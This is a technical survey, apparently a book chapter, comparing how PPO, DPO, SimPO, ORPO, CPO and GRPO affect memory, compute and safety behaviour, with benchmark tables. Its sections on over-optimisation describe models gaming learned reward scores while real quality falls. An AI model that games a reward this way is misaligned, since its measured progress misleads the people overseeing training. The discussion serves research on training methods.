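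The example shows what the loss permits, but actual training may behave differently. Real language models also give every answer some probability. Xu and colleagues therefore trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight answers. One wrong answer was missing from the data, and DPO raised its probability from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also overrated some answers missing from the data, but the KL penalty kept the policy from favouring them.

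DPO also has no separate model to score new answers during training. The human labels are fixed and independent of the policy, but they cover only the recorded answers. The implicit reward can score any answer, but it is calculated from the policy's own probabilities and changes with every update. If the policy starts writing harmful answers unlike any in the dataset, the DPO loss does not reflect it. A lab has to look for such behaviour between rounds, as Meta did by having annotators compare new answers.

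### PPO and DPO with the same data

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on safety using SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to put safety first, then scored the results with two models not used in training. The helpfulness scores below are relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset.

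| Training | Share of answers judged safe | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra fine-tuning on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |

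Plain DPO did poorly largely because the supervised model had learned from a general instruction dataset, so its answers differed from those in SafeRLHF. Extra fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe answers reduced this difference, and removing pairs with the same safety label helped further.

Iterative DPO matched PPO's safety, but its answers were less helpful. In each round, the latest policy generated new answers, a learned reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the resulting pairs. This restored the newly generated answers and separate reward model that DPO had removed, but kept them outside the training loop. Each round also used the latest policy as its new reference model, which is the model DPO keeps the policy close to during training.

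PPO's advantage was larger in programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% after supervised training and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO, it solved none and wrote meaningless fragments of code. Iterative DPO reached only 3.2%, even though test cases could distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones.

These results required a well-tuned version of PPO. On another benchmark, APPS, PPO with a standard set-up and small batches cut the share of introductory problems that the model solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages, using much larger batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised the share to 44.4%. Xu and colleagues made the last change because a fixed reference model could hold the policy back on difficult tasks. A lab without the resources for large batches or repeated tuning may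 therefore get much worse results from PPO than those in the table.

Ivison and colleagues found a smaller gap. They trained Tülu 2, an openly released model with 13 billion parameters, with PPO and with DPO on each of five preference datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across 11 benchmarks. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 points higher in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

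PPO also led by 2.3 points on safety, but the lead came from one dataset. The safety score combines a test for toxic text with a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones. Tülu 2 scored 91.8 before it was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots. Afterward it scored 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods scored within a point of each other, and DPO was slightly ahead on average.

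Ivison and colleagues concluded that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. Models trained with either method picked up that preference, but those trained with PPO picked up less of it. PPO's penalty on fresh answers could be one reason, though the methods differ in other ways too. The data mattered more than the algorithm, since DPO scored 93.4 with another human-labelled dataset. Replacing PPO's 13B reward model with a 70B one made little difference, moving the safety score from 91.8 to 91.9 on the best dataset. When the Allen Institute later built Tülu 3, it again found that PPO scored close to DPO.

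### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues had left open whether DPO would suffer from over-optimisation, which Stiennon and colleagues had seen when their summaries got worse as scores rose. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton had studied this problem in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of several answers. They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people and trained a second reward model on its judgements, so that they could track the gold-standard score as they optimised against the second model.

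DPO can still over-optimise, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at all three model sizes tested (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and across different limits on the KL divergence. The researchers lacked the computing power to test larger models. A falling DPO loss is therefore no better evidence of improvement than a rising reward-model score, and a lab still needs a held-out evaluator to decide when to stop training.

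### How training on refusals reduced refusals

In outcome B of the worked example, DPO lowered the probability of the preferred answer. Several groups had seen this in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called it likelihood displacement and asked which answers gain the lost probability. This does little harm if those answers mean much the same as the preferred one, but they can also mean the opposite.

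The simplest experiments used a single prompt and one-word answers. When the researchers trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and "Yes" became much more likely. This result ruled out several earlier explanations, such as conflicts between training examples.

The cause is how a language model chooses its next token. The model multiplies an internal vector, the hidden state, by a vector for each token in the vocabulary, and tokens with higher products become more likely. DPO moves the hidden state along the difference between the preferred token's vector and the rejected token's vector (preferred minus rejected). "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so most of what they share, including the sense of denial, cancels out.

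Suppose each vector has two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−1.2, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). The direction of the update is (0.2, −1). A step in that direction raises the score of "Yes" by 0.2 and lowers that of "No" by 0.2. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which favours "No", so whether the score of "No" rises or falls overall depends on which effect is stronger.

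Razin and colleagues then tested safety training on two chat models, Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in a set of unsafe prompts. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose between them. The models already refused most of the prompts, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of them.

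DPO made the models refuse less often. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on prompts held back for testing. The only goal of the training was to increase refusals, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the drop. In many pairs, DPO lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another, as with "No" and "Never", and some of that probability went to answers that complied.

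Adding a supervised term to the loss, as Meta did for Llama 3, prevented the drop. Filtering the data worked better. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar two answers look to the model, the centered hidden embedding similarity or CHES score:

CHES(y_w, y_l) = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's hidden states over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers, and ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ is the inner product of the two sums. A high score predicts a large fall in the preferred answer's probability. Computing the score takes one forward pass over the dataset, which requires much less compute than training. The researchers adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Training on these pairs raised refusal rates by more than the supervised term did. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.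 Training instead on human-labelled answers from a varied set of models caused no displacement.

Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, where displacement may usually be harmless. Safety training is more vulnerable to displacement because a model that already behaves fairly well tends to produce pairs of similar refusals. Meta had taken precautions against this before their study appeared. It added the supervised term, discarded pairs of similar quality, and built safety pairs whose answers were nearly orthogonal in an embedding space, meaning their vectors had little in common. Meta found such pairs particularly effective for teaching the model to tell good answers from bad ones.

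In Meta's own safety tests, Llama 3 405B broke safety rules significantly less often than another open model, but it also refused more harmless requests. Meta did not name the other model, and outsiders cannot reproduce the tests because the prompts are internal. For deployment, Meta released Llama Guard 3, a separate model that can screen prompts and answers. It gives developers an independent check on new outputs, but only after training has ended.

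### DPO since Llama 3

By 2026, reinforcement learning was again the main use of computing power after pretraining. Besta and colleagues describe it as the computationally dominant approach for reasoning models, many of which are trained with GRPO or a similar method. Researchers have also adapted DPO to reasoning by repeating it over several rounds or comparing individual steps of a solution.

The shift fits the programming results of Xu and colleagues, in which PPO learned from test cases but DPO did not. In mathematics and programming, a verifier can score new answers, so training doesn't need the reward model that DPO was meant to avoid. GRPO also removes the critic, the other large use of memory and compute, while still training on new rollouts. DPO probably keeps more of its appeal for open-ended conversation, where no program can check an answer. Methods such as SimPO and ORPO have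 since simplified DPO further by removing the reference model.

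## Preference training without a reference model

In the first half of 2024, three research groups published CPO, ORPO and SimPO, methods that learn from preference pairs, as DPO does, but use no reference model. By the arithmetic in the background section, omitting the reference model should save 14 of the 126 GB of memory that DPO needs for a 7-billion-parameter model.

### CPO's uniform reference

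Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, wanted to train a translation model and gave cost as a reason for changing DPO. They wrote that storing and running a second model doubles both the memory and the processing time. Their solution was to replace the reference model with a uniform distribution, which gives every answer the same probability. The two reference terms in the DPO loss are then equal and cancel:

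loss = −log σ( β · log π(y_w|x) − β · log π(y_l|x) ) − log π(y_w|x)

As before, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. The researchers added the last term, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer, to keep the policy close to the preferred data.

They also proved that the first term is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the DPO loss when the reference model is ideal, meaning that it already produces the preferred answers with the right probabilities. Standard DPO uses the starting model as its reference, so the proof doesn't show that the first term keeps the trained model close to the starting model, which is the reference model's safety role.

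A separate reference model doubles memory use only in some set-ups. When every parameter is trainable, the frozen copy adds about an eighth to memory use. But Xu, Sharaf and colleagues trained only 12 million adapter parameters on top of a frozen 13-billion-parameter model. The model's weights take about 26 GB, and a separate reference model would add another 26 GB.

On translations out of English, an automatic quality model scored the starting model at 82.7, the DPO version at 82.1 and the CPO version at 85.7. CPO's gain may not come from removing the reference model, because adding the supervised term to DPO also improved DPO significantly.

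### ORPO's single stage

DPO normally follows a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, combined the two stages. They had fine-tuned a small model on preferred answers alone and found that the rejected answers became more likely as well, sometimes even more likely than the preferred ones. Their loss adds a mild penalty for this:

loss = −log P(y_w|x) − λ · log σ( log[ odds(y_w|x) / odds(y_l|x) ] )

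P(y|x) is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and the odds are P/(1 − P). Suppose P is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one. The odds are then 1 and 0.67, and the second term is 0.51 before weighting. With λ = 0.1, it adds 0.05 to the loss, while the supervised term adds 0.69, so most of the loss comes from the term that trains the model to imitate preferred answers.

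ORPO starts from a pretrained model, so there is no fine-tuned assistant to serve as a reference. Keeping the model close to its starting point would do little for safety, because a pretrained model has few trained refusals to preserve.

Hong and colleagues argued that ORPO saves memory and halves the forward passes per batch, from four to two, but they reported no measured savings. The backward passes, which require more computation, remain. By the operation counts in the background section, ORPO reduces the computation per pair by a quarter, and it also avoids the computation of a separate supervised stage.

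ORPO's performance relative to DPO depended on model size. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, a reward model scored ORPO's answers higher than DPO's 42% of the time for a 125-million-parameter model and 71% of the time for a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The researchers tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, and they could not evaluate the output of their own DPO run on Llama 2 7B.

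### The SimPO loss

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, listed the reference model's cost as a drawback of DPO, but most of their argument concerned a mismatch between training and use. DPO rewards an answer for becoming more likely than it was under the reference model. When the model writes text, only its current probabilities matter. SimPO uses these directly:

loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ )

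Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, so each log-probability becomes an average per token. The margin γ is a fixed amount by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the other's.

In the wasp-sting example from the DPO section, suppose the preferred answer has 40 tokens and the rambling one 76. Their starting log-probabilities of −40 and −38 become averages of −1.0 and −0.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the two losses compare as follows:

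| State of the policy | Average for preferred answer | Average for rejected answer | DPO loss | SimPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| Later, outcome A | −0.93 | −0.59 | 0.31 | 1.84 |

In outcome A, DPO's implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, but the policy still gives the rambling answer a higher probability per token. SimPO's loss stays high until that order reverses. Meng and colleagues found this mismatch in almost half of the training pairs that DPO had ranked correctly.

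Averaging the log-probability over tokens prevents a bias towards length. Every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability, so when the preferred answer is longer, training on totals has to inflate the probabilities of long texts. Without the averaging, SimPO's models wrote long, repetitive answers. The bias is weaker in DPO because the reference model's log-probability also falls with length, and subtracting it cancels part of the effect.

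The margin pushes training to make the preferred answer clearly more likely than the rejected one. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the formula gives the preferred answer a 50% chance of winning only when its typical token is 1.65 times as likely as the rejected answer's. Raising the margin kept improving how well the model ranked held-out pairs, but beyond a certain point its answers got worse. This resembles the over-optimisation that Stiennon and colleagues saw with a reward model.

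Removing the reference model also changes how far training moves the policy on each pair. DPO starts every pair at the same loss and measures how far the policy moves from the reference model. SimPO makes its largest updates on pairs that the starting model ranks wrongly, and its loss does not measure how far the policy has moved to correct them.

### Savings and benchmark gains

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with a standard DPO implementation on Llama 3 8B, using eight H100 GPUs. SimPO reduced run time by roughly 20% and peak memory per GPU by about 10%. These savings are close to the background section's estimates that removing the reference model would reduce computation by 25% and memory by 11%.

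The main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers also written by GPT-4 Turbo. The win rates below are corrected for length. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. Each figure is an average over the same four starting models, two based on Mistral 7B and two on Llama 3 8B.

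| Training | Reference model | Supervised term | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | n/a | n/a | 14.4 | 45.9 | 51.0 |
| DPO | yes | no | 25.1 | 37.6 | 58.1 |
| SimPO | no | no | 30.1 | 34.9 | 59.8 |
| CPO | no | yes | 18.3 | 46.5 | 55.7 |
| ORPO | no | yes | 20.0 | 48.4 | 56.2 |

SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.8 to 6.4 points. That gain was a better reason to adopt SimPO than its 10% memory saving, and performance was the paper's main argument for the method. Lower resource use was a more important argument for CPO and ORPO, since both scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with all four starting models.

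Later comparisons did not consistently reproduce SimPO's lead. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained an early version of their 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, the preference dataset SimPO's developers had also used. The model averaged 55.7 before preference training, 55.2 after DPO, and 51.8 and 52.9 with two SimPO settings. A length-normalized version of DPO, which keeps the reference model, reached 57.3, and the team adopted it. They tried more settings for this version than for SimPO, and one scored 46.8, so tuning may account for part of the gap.

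*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports a closer result between SimPO and DPO on the finished supervised version of Tülu 3, with a wider search of SimPO settings. SimPO averaged 62.4 over 11 benchmarks and DPO averaged 63.4. On AlpacaEval 2, where SimPO had originally done best, SimPO scored 28.4 and DPO scored 36.1.

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that SimPO ranked 51.2% of pairs correctly on one 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 48.0% for DPO. On another, all the methods scored within 0.6 points of each other. The paper attributes this to a frozen reference becoming outdated as the policy improves, which matters less if the starting model already fits the preferences well. But guessing would rank about half the pairs correctly, so neither result shows much learning.

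### Forgetting, honesty and refusals

The GSM8K math scores give some evidence about forgetting. SimPO lowered them more than DPO did on average, and one Llama 3 model fell from 46.3 to 31.5 with SimPO, compared with 38.7 with DPO. Yet CPO and ORPO, which also have no reference model, kept the starting models' average or improved on it. Their supervised term probably protected this skill better than DPO's reference model did. A supervised term doesn't always prevent forgetting, however. RRHF, an older method with a supervised term and no reference model, reduced one Mistral model's score from 28.1 to 4.8.

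Meng and colleagues acknowledged the losses in mathematics. One explanation they offered is that training may not make the preferred answers more likely, a problem Razin and colleagues found in safety training. This is especially harmful when a single token separates a correct answer from a wrong one.

The SimPO researchers acknowledge in their limitations section that the method "does not explicitly consider safety and honesty aspects" and that UltraFeedback mainly concerns helpfulness. They call for work on safety constraints and more safety-focused tests. They found the TruthfulQA results somewhat encouraging, since SimPO beat DPO with three of the four starting models. But TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, not whether it refuses dangerous requests or resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The 11 benchmarks in *The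 Delta Learning Hypothesis* do not cover refusals either, and the Tülu 3 comparison gives only one average per setting.

Meng and colleagues measured how far SimPO training moved a model from its starting point. The KL divergence was reasonably small, which they attributed to a low learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of language models. They saw no collapse with proper tuning, but warned that without an explicit constraint a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. They measured divergence on preferred answers from a held-out dataset, so they could have missed changes in other answers the model might write.

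*Fine-Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Automatic Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) describes choosing SimPO to avoid the memory and computation that a reference model requires. When SimPO was used alone, the model sometimes departed from the instructions in its prompt. The researchers added a supervised loss to reduce this, much as CPO's developers had done.

Because DPO's anchor covers only the answers in its dataset, dropping it probably gives up less protection than dropping PPO's KL penalty.

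### Storing the reference model's probabilities

Because DPO trains on a fixed dataset, a lab can compute the reference model's outputs in advance instead of holding that model in GPU memory during training. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues ran the initial model over the dataset once, stored the probabilities it assigned to each answer, and looked them up during training. They also processed the preferred and rejected answers separately, which saved more memory. In their tests, the training losses were nearly identical to those of standard DPO.

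DPO needs only two stored values per pair, one for each answer. At four bytes per value, the roughly 330,000 pairs used for the 70B model take up about 2.6 MB, while the reference model's weights take up 140 GB. *SimPO* notes in a footnote that DPO could match its memory use by running the reference model's passes separately, although this was not standard practice.

Computing the reference model's log-probabilities for DPO in advance still takes one forward pass over the data. If training goes through the dataset once, as in the final Tülu 3 runs, SimPO still uses about 25% less computation than DPO. Over three passes the saving shrinks to 10%, because DPO can reuse the stored log-probabilities. A lab can also reuse them when it tries different learning rates or values of β, provided the data and the starting model stay the same.

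Storing values in advance does not work for reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps writing new answers for the reference model to score.

### Switching off an adapter

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) offers another way to keep the reference model, and this one also works for new answers. As Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, describe it, LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two much smaller trainable matrices:

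W = W₀ + BA

Removing the BA term restores the original model, so one copy of the large weights can serve as both the policy (adapter on) and the reference model (adapter off). This saves memory, but the second pass still takes time.

Switching off the adapters to recover the reference model would have removed the need for most of the extra memory that CPO's developers complained about. However, their starting model already contained an adapter from earlier training, so switching off all adapters could have recovered the model from before that training instead. Keeping a frozen copy of the 12-million-parameter adapter would have avoided this problem and taken about 24 MB, compared with 26 GB for a second full model.

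An adapter may also limit drift by itself, because it restricts the changes training can make. Rottman and colleagues trained models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with GRPO and LoRA, and found that removing the KL penalty saved time without reducing accuracy on reasoning tasks. The policy moved further from its starting point when the adapter's matrices were larger. Rottman and colleagues called the work exploratory, and accuracy on reasoning tasks does not show whether a model's refusals survived.

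With these two techniques available, saving memory is a poor reason to drop the reference model from training on fixed pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists memory first among SimPO's advantages, with a saving of 70 to 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, and warns that a model without a reference to anchor it has more freedom to drift or collapse. Dropping the reference model also avoids an extra forward pass and simplifies the code, but these savings are modest. A stronger reason is that a weak reference model can hold the policy back. A lab that drops it for this reason is letting the policy change more, so it would need to test again for the safety behaviour it wants to keep.

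### Released models

Each method's developers released models trained with it. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues published the ALMA-R translation models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Hong and colleagues published two 7-billion-parameter Mistral-ORPO models. SimPO's best-known model is a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. In September 2024 it ranked first on Chatbot Arena among models under 10 billion parameters and 25th overall, compared with 36th for Google's original.

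These were research releases built on other organisations' pretrained models, so they are weak evidence that large labs were using reference-free losses in production. Llama 3 and Tülu 3, which both include 405-billion-parameter models, used versions of DPO that kept the reference model.

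## How DeepSeek removed the critic with GRPO

Removing the reference model saves little memory, but the critic takes up 112 of the 252 GB that PPO needs in the 7-billion-parameter example. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, removed the critic in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same prompt instead. DeepSeek used GRPO again for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, and much of the field adopted the method. Labs have since begun to use critics again, partly because of cost.

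### The group average as a baseline

PPO reinforces answers that do better than the critic predicted. GRPO needs no prediction, because the policy answers each prompt several times and the average score shows how well it usually does. A reward model or verifier scores the G answers in a group, and answer i gets the advantage

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary.

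Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and a verifier gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones. If two are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Other results give these values:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
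|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | n/a | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | n/a |

A rare correct answer to a hard problem gets a large positive advantage, and a rare wrong answer to an easy one gets a large negative advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to groups where most answers are right or most are wrong. In a group with one correct answer, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 66% of the total for an evenly split group, compared with 44% without the division.

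A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division for this reason. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, note that the effect is limited when rewards are 0 or 1, because a group of up to 16 answers that includes both rewards has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. Continuous scores have no such minimum. In one of their simulated control tasks, rewards in some groups came to vary 300,000 times as much as in others, yet the division gave all the groups the same weight. Learned reward models also produce continuous scores, so if one rates eight nearly identical answers within 0.01 of each other, GRPO could turn differences that are mostly noise into full-sized advantages.

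### Clipping and the KL term

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, A. GRPO then adjusts the policy to increase this quantity, averaged over the tokens and answers in the group:

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · D

Here ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. The clip function limits ρ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, as in PPO. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.20 and ε is 0.2, the objective does not increase further when training raises that probability above 0.24 for a good answer or lowers it below 0.16 for a bad one.

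The last term is the KL penalty, which GRPO estimates for each token as

D = π_ref/π − log( π_ref/π ) − 1

D is zero when the policy and the reference model give a token the same probability, and positive otherwise. It is 0.19 when the policy's probability is twice the reference model's, and 0.31 when it is half. PPO subtracts its penalty from the reward, but GRPO puts it in the training objective, which keeps it out of the advantage calculation. DeepSeek later gave a second reason for the change. PPO's penalties add up over the tokens of an answer, so they may discourage the long answers that reasoning models need.

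For its mathematics model, DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each question, set β to 0.04 and scored the answers with a learned reward model. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on the easier GSM8K.

### DeepSeek's reasons

*DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for removing the critic. The first is that a critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it "brings a substantial memory and computational burden". The second is that a good critic is hard to train, because it has to predict the reward after every token while the reward model usually scores only the last one.

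*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature*, gives the same two reasons and adds that long reasoning makes the second problem worse. A model that often revises its work may later contradict what it has written, so the final reward is hard to predict from an unfinished answer. Neither reason concerns safety. Besta and colleagues likewise attribute GRPO's popularity largely to lower memory use and simpler rollouts at scale.

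R1's base model has 671 billion parameters, although it uses only 37 billion for each token. By the byte counts in the background section, a critic of the same size would need 10.7 TB of memory, about a quarter of the 41 TB on the 512 GPUs that DeepSeek used. That is a large share, but not obviously too much. A critic of 6 billion parameters, like InstructGPT's, would need less than 0.1 TB. In arguing against PPO, DeepSeek assumed that the critic would be similar in size to the policy and did not consider a small one.

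### R1's training and its cost

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the pretrained model using GRPO alone. It trained R1 with supervised fine-tuning as well, running GRPO both before and after the main fine-tuning round. For reasoning problems, the reward came from rules that checked the final answer. R1's last stage also used learned reward models for general requests.

For each update of R1-Zero, the policy generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and 65,536 later. Over 10,400 updates, this comes to about 5.3 million answers, roughly 20 times as many as in InstructGPT's PPO run. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

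DeepSeek published the GPU time and a cost estimate based on renting each H800 GPU for $2 an hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total leaves out the pretraining of the base model and DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model.

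DeepSeek also loosened the limits on how far the policy could move. It cut β from 0.04 to 0.001, and in R1's first GRPO stage it set ε to 10, compared with 0.2 in a typical PPO run. By the formula above, a token's probability could rise to 11 times its old value before clipping took effect, and clipping never limited a fall because 1 − ε was negative. DeepSeek explained that lower values of ε removed the training signal from many tokens and made the model worse, while higher values risked instability.

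DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 updates, or about 25 times during the R1-Zero run. The KL penalty therefore penalized only changes since the last replacement, and the policy could keep moving further from the starting model. DeepSeek explained that a policy can move far from its original reference over thousands of updates, and that replacing the reference balances exploration and stability.

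R1-Zero therefore trained for longer than InstructGPT and Llama 2-Chat, and its reference model was not fixed as theirs were. Both choices weakened the constraint that keeps the policy near an earlier model. DeepSeek made them to improve performance rather than to save memory. Other labs have since dropped the KL term altogether.

### How a default setting held PPO back

DeepSeek's own comparison of the two algorithms turned on one setting in PPO. PPO usually calculates advantages with a method called generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

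A_t = δ_t + λ · δ_{t+1} + λ² · δ_{t+2} + …

Each δ is the change in the critic's prediction from one token to the next. The last δ is the actual reward minus the critic's final prediction. With λ = 1, the predictions in between cancel, so the advantage is the reward minus the critic's prediction at token t. With a smaller λ, the advantage depends less on the distant reward and more on the critic's next few predictions.

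Most open-source versions of PPO set λ to 0.95. For a token 100 places before the end of an answer, the term that contains the reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. In an answer thousands of tokens long, the training signal for nearly all the tokens therefore comes almost entirely from the critic's predictions.

DeepSeek trained a 16-billion-parameter model on MATH with both PPO and GRPO. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but came close to it at λ = 1. We would expect similar results at λ = 1, because the critic then serves only as a baseline, as GRPO's group average does. The main argument for GRPO is therefore that it uses fewer resources. *DeepSeek-R1* says that PPO requires a search for the right λ, as well as memory and computation for the critic, and calls GRPO more practical "especially when training large-scale models with constrained resources".

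### What the group average cannot provide

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematical proof whose only mistake is a small calculation error at the end. GRPO penalises the whole proof, including the sound reasoning before the error. A good critic would predict a high reward until the error and a lower one after it, so the penalty would fall mostly on the tokens responsible. Good steps appear more often in correct answers, so GRPO can still learn which steps help, but it needs more answers to do so than a method with a good critic.

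*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO in which a second kind of reward model scores every step of a solution. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that follow it. This version requires another learned model, and DeepSeek used no learned reward models for reasoning problems in R1's reinforcement learning.

GRPO also loses the training signal from prompts on which every answer gets the same score. All the advantages are then zero, as the table of eight answers shows, so the policy learns nothing from answers the lab spent compute generating. If the policy solves a problem 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight will contain no correct answer, as will 72% of groups of 16 and 27% of groups of 64. A critic can still provide a signal on these prompts. If it predicted a 30% chance of success and all eight answers failed, PPO at λ = 1 would give each answer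 an advantage of −0.3.

Larger groups reduce this waste, but they require either generating more answers or using fewer prompts. R1-Zero generated 512 answers per update for 32 questions, whereas PPO could have used the same number of answers to cover 512 questions.

### ByteDance's repairs to PPO

Three months after R1's release, researchers at ByteDance argued in *VAPO* (2025) that critics had failed on long reasoning for fixable reasons. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and tested it on the 2024 AIME. The table below includes DAPO, an improved critic-free method.

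| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5 |
| GRPO, as DeepSeek ran it | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without pretraining the critic | 11 |
| VAPO with one λ for both policy and critic | 33 |
| VAPO without adjusting λ to answer length | 45 |

Standard PPO training collapsed, and the model stopped reasoning and answered at once. The researchers traced this to starting the critic as a copy of the reward model, a common practice that InstructGPT had followed. A reward model learns to score finished answers, so it scores unfinished ones too low. VAPO therefore trains the critic for 50 steps before the policy begins to learn.

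The critic itself learns with λ = 1, so it always sees the actual reward. For the policy, λ depends on the answer's length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 · l)

This gives 0.98 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.998 for a 10,000-token one, so the reward's influence reaches further back in a longer answer.

Some of VAPO's advantage over GRPO came from changes unrelated to the critic. VAPO used DAPO's wider upper clipping limit, and its score fell to 46 without that limit. It also followed DAPO in weighting all tokens equally. DeepSeek's original formula averages within each answer first, so a token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens counts a tenth as much as one in a wrong answer of 1,000. VAPO also kept GRPO's groups of 16 answers per prompt, which worked slightly better than using more prompts with one answer each.

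VAPO matched DAPO's score with 60% as many updates. However, each update takes more compute with a critic, and the comparison counts updates rather than GPU-hours. It shows that a critic can improve the result, but not that it saves compute.

### When a critic pays for itself

Wei and colleagues, at Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, noted that papers like this one usually compare methods at a single batch size (the number of rollouts in each update). They did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, at batch sizes from 4 to 65,536. PPO and GRPO used the same training objective but calculated advantages differently.

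Their explanation begins with two ways in which an update can point in the wrong direction. Random variation between rollouts adds noise, which larger batches average out. A critic's mistakes add a bias that remains however large the batch is. They summarise both in an approximation for how closely an update matches the ideal direction, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation:

match ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

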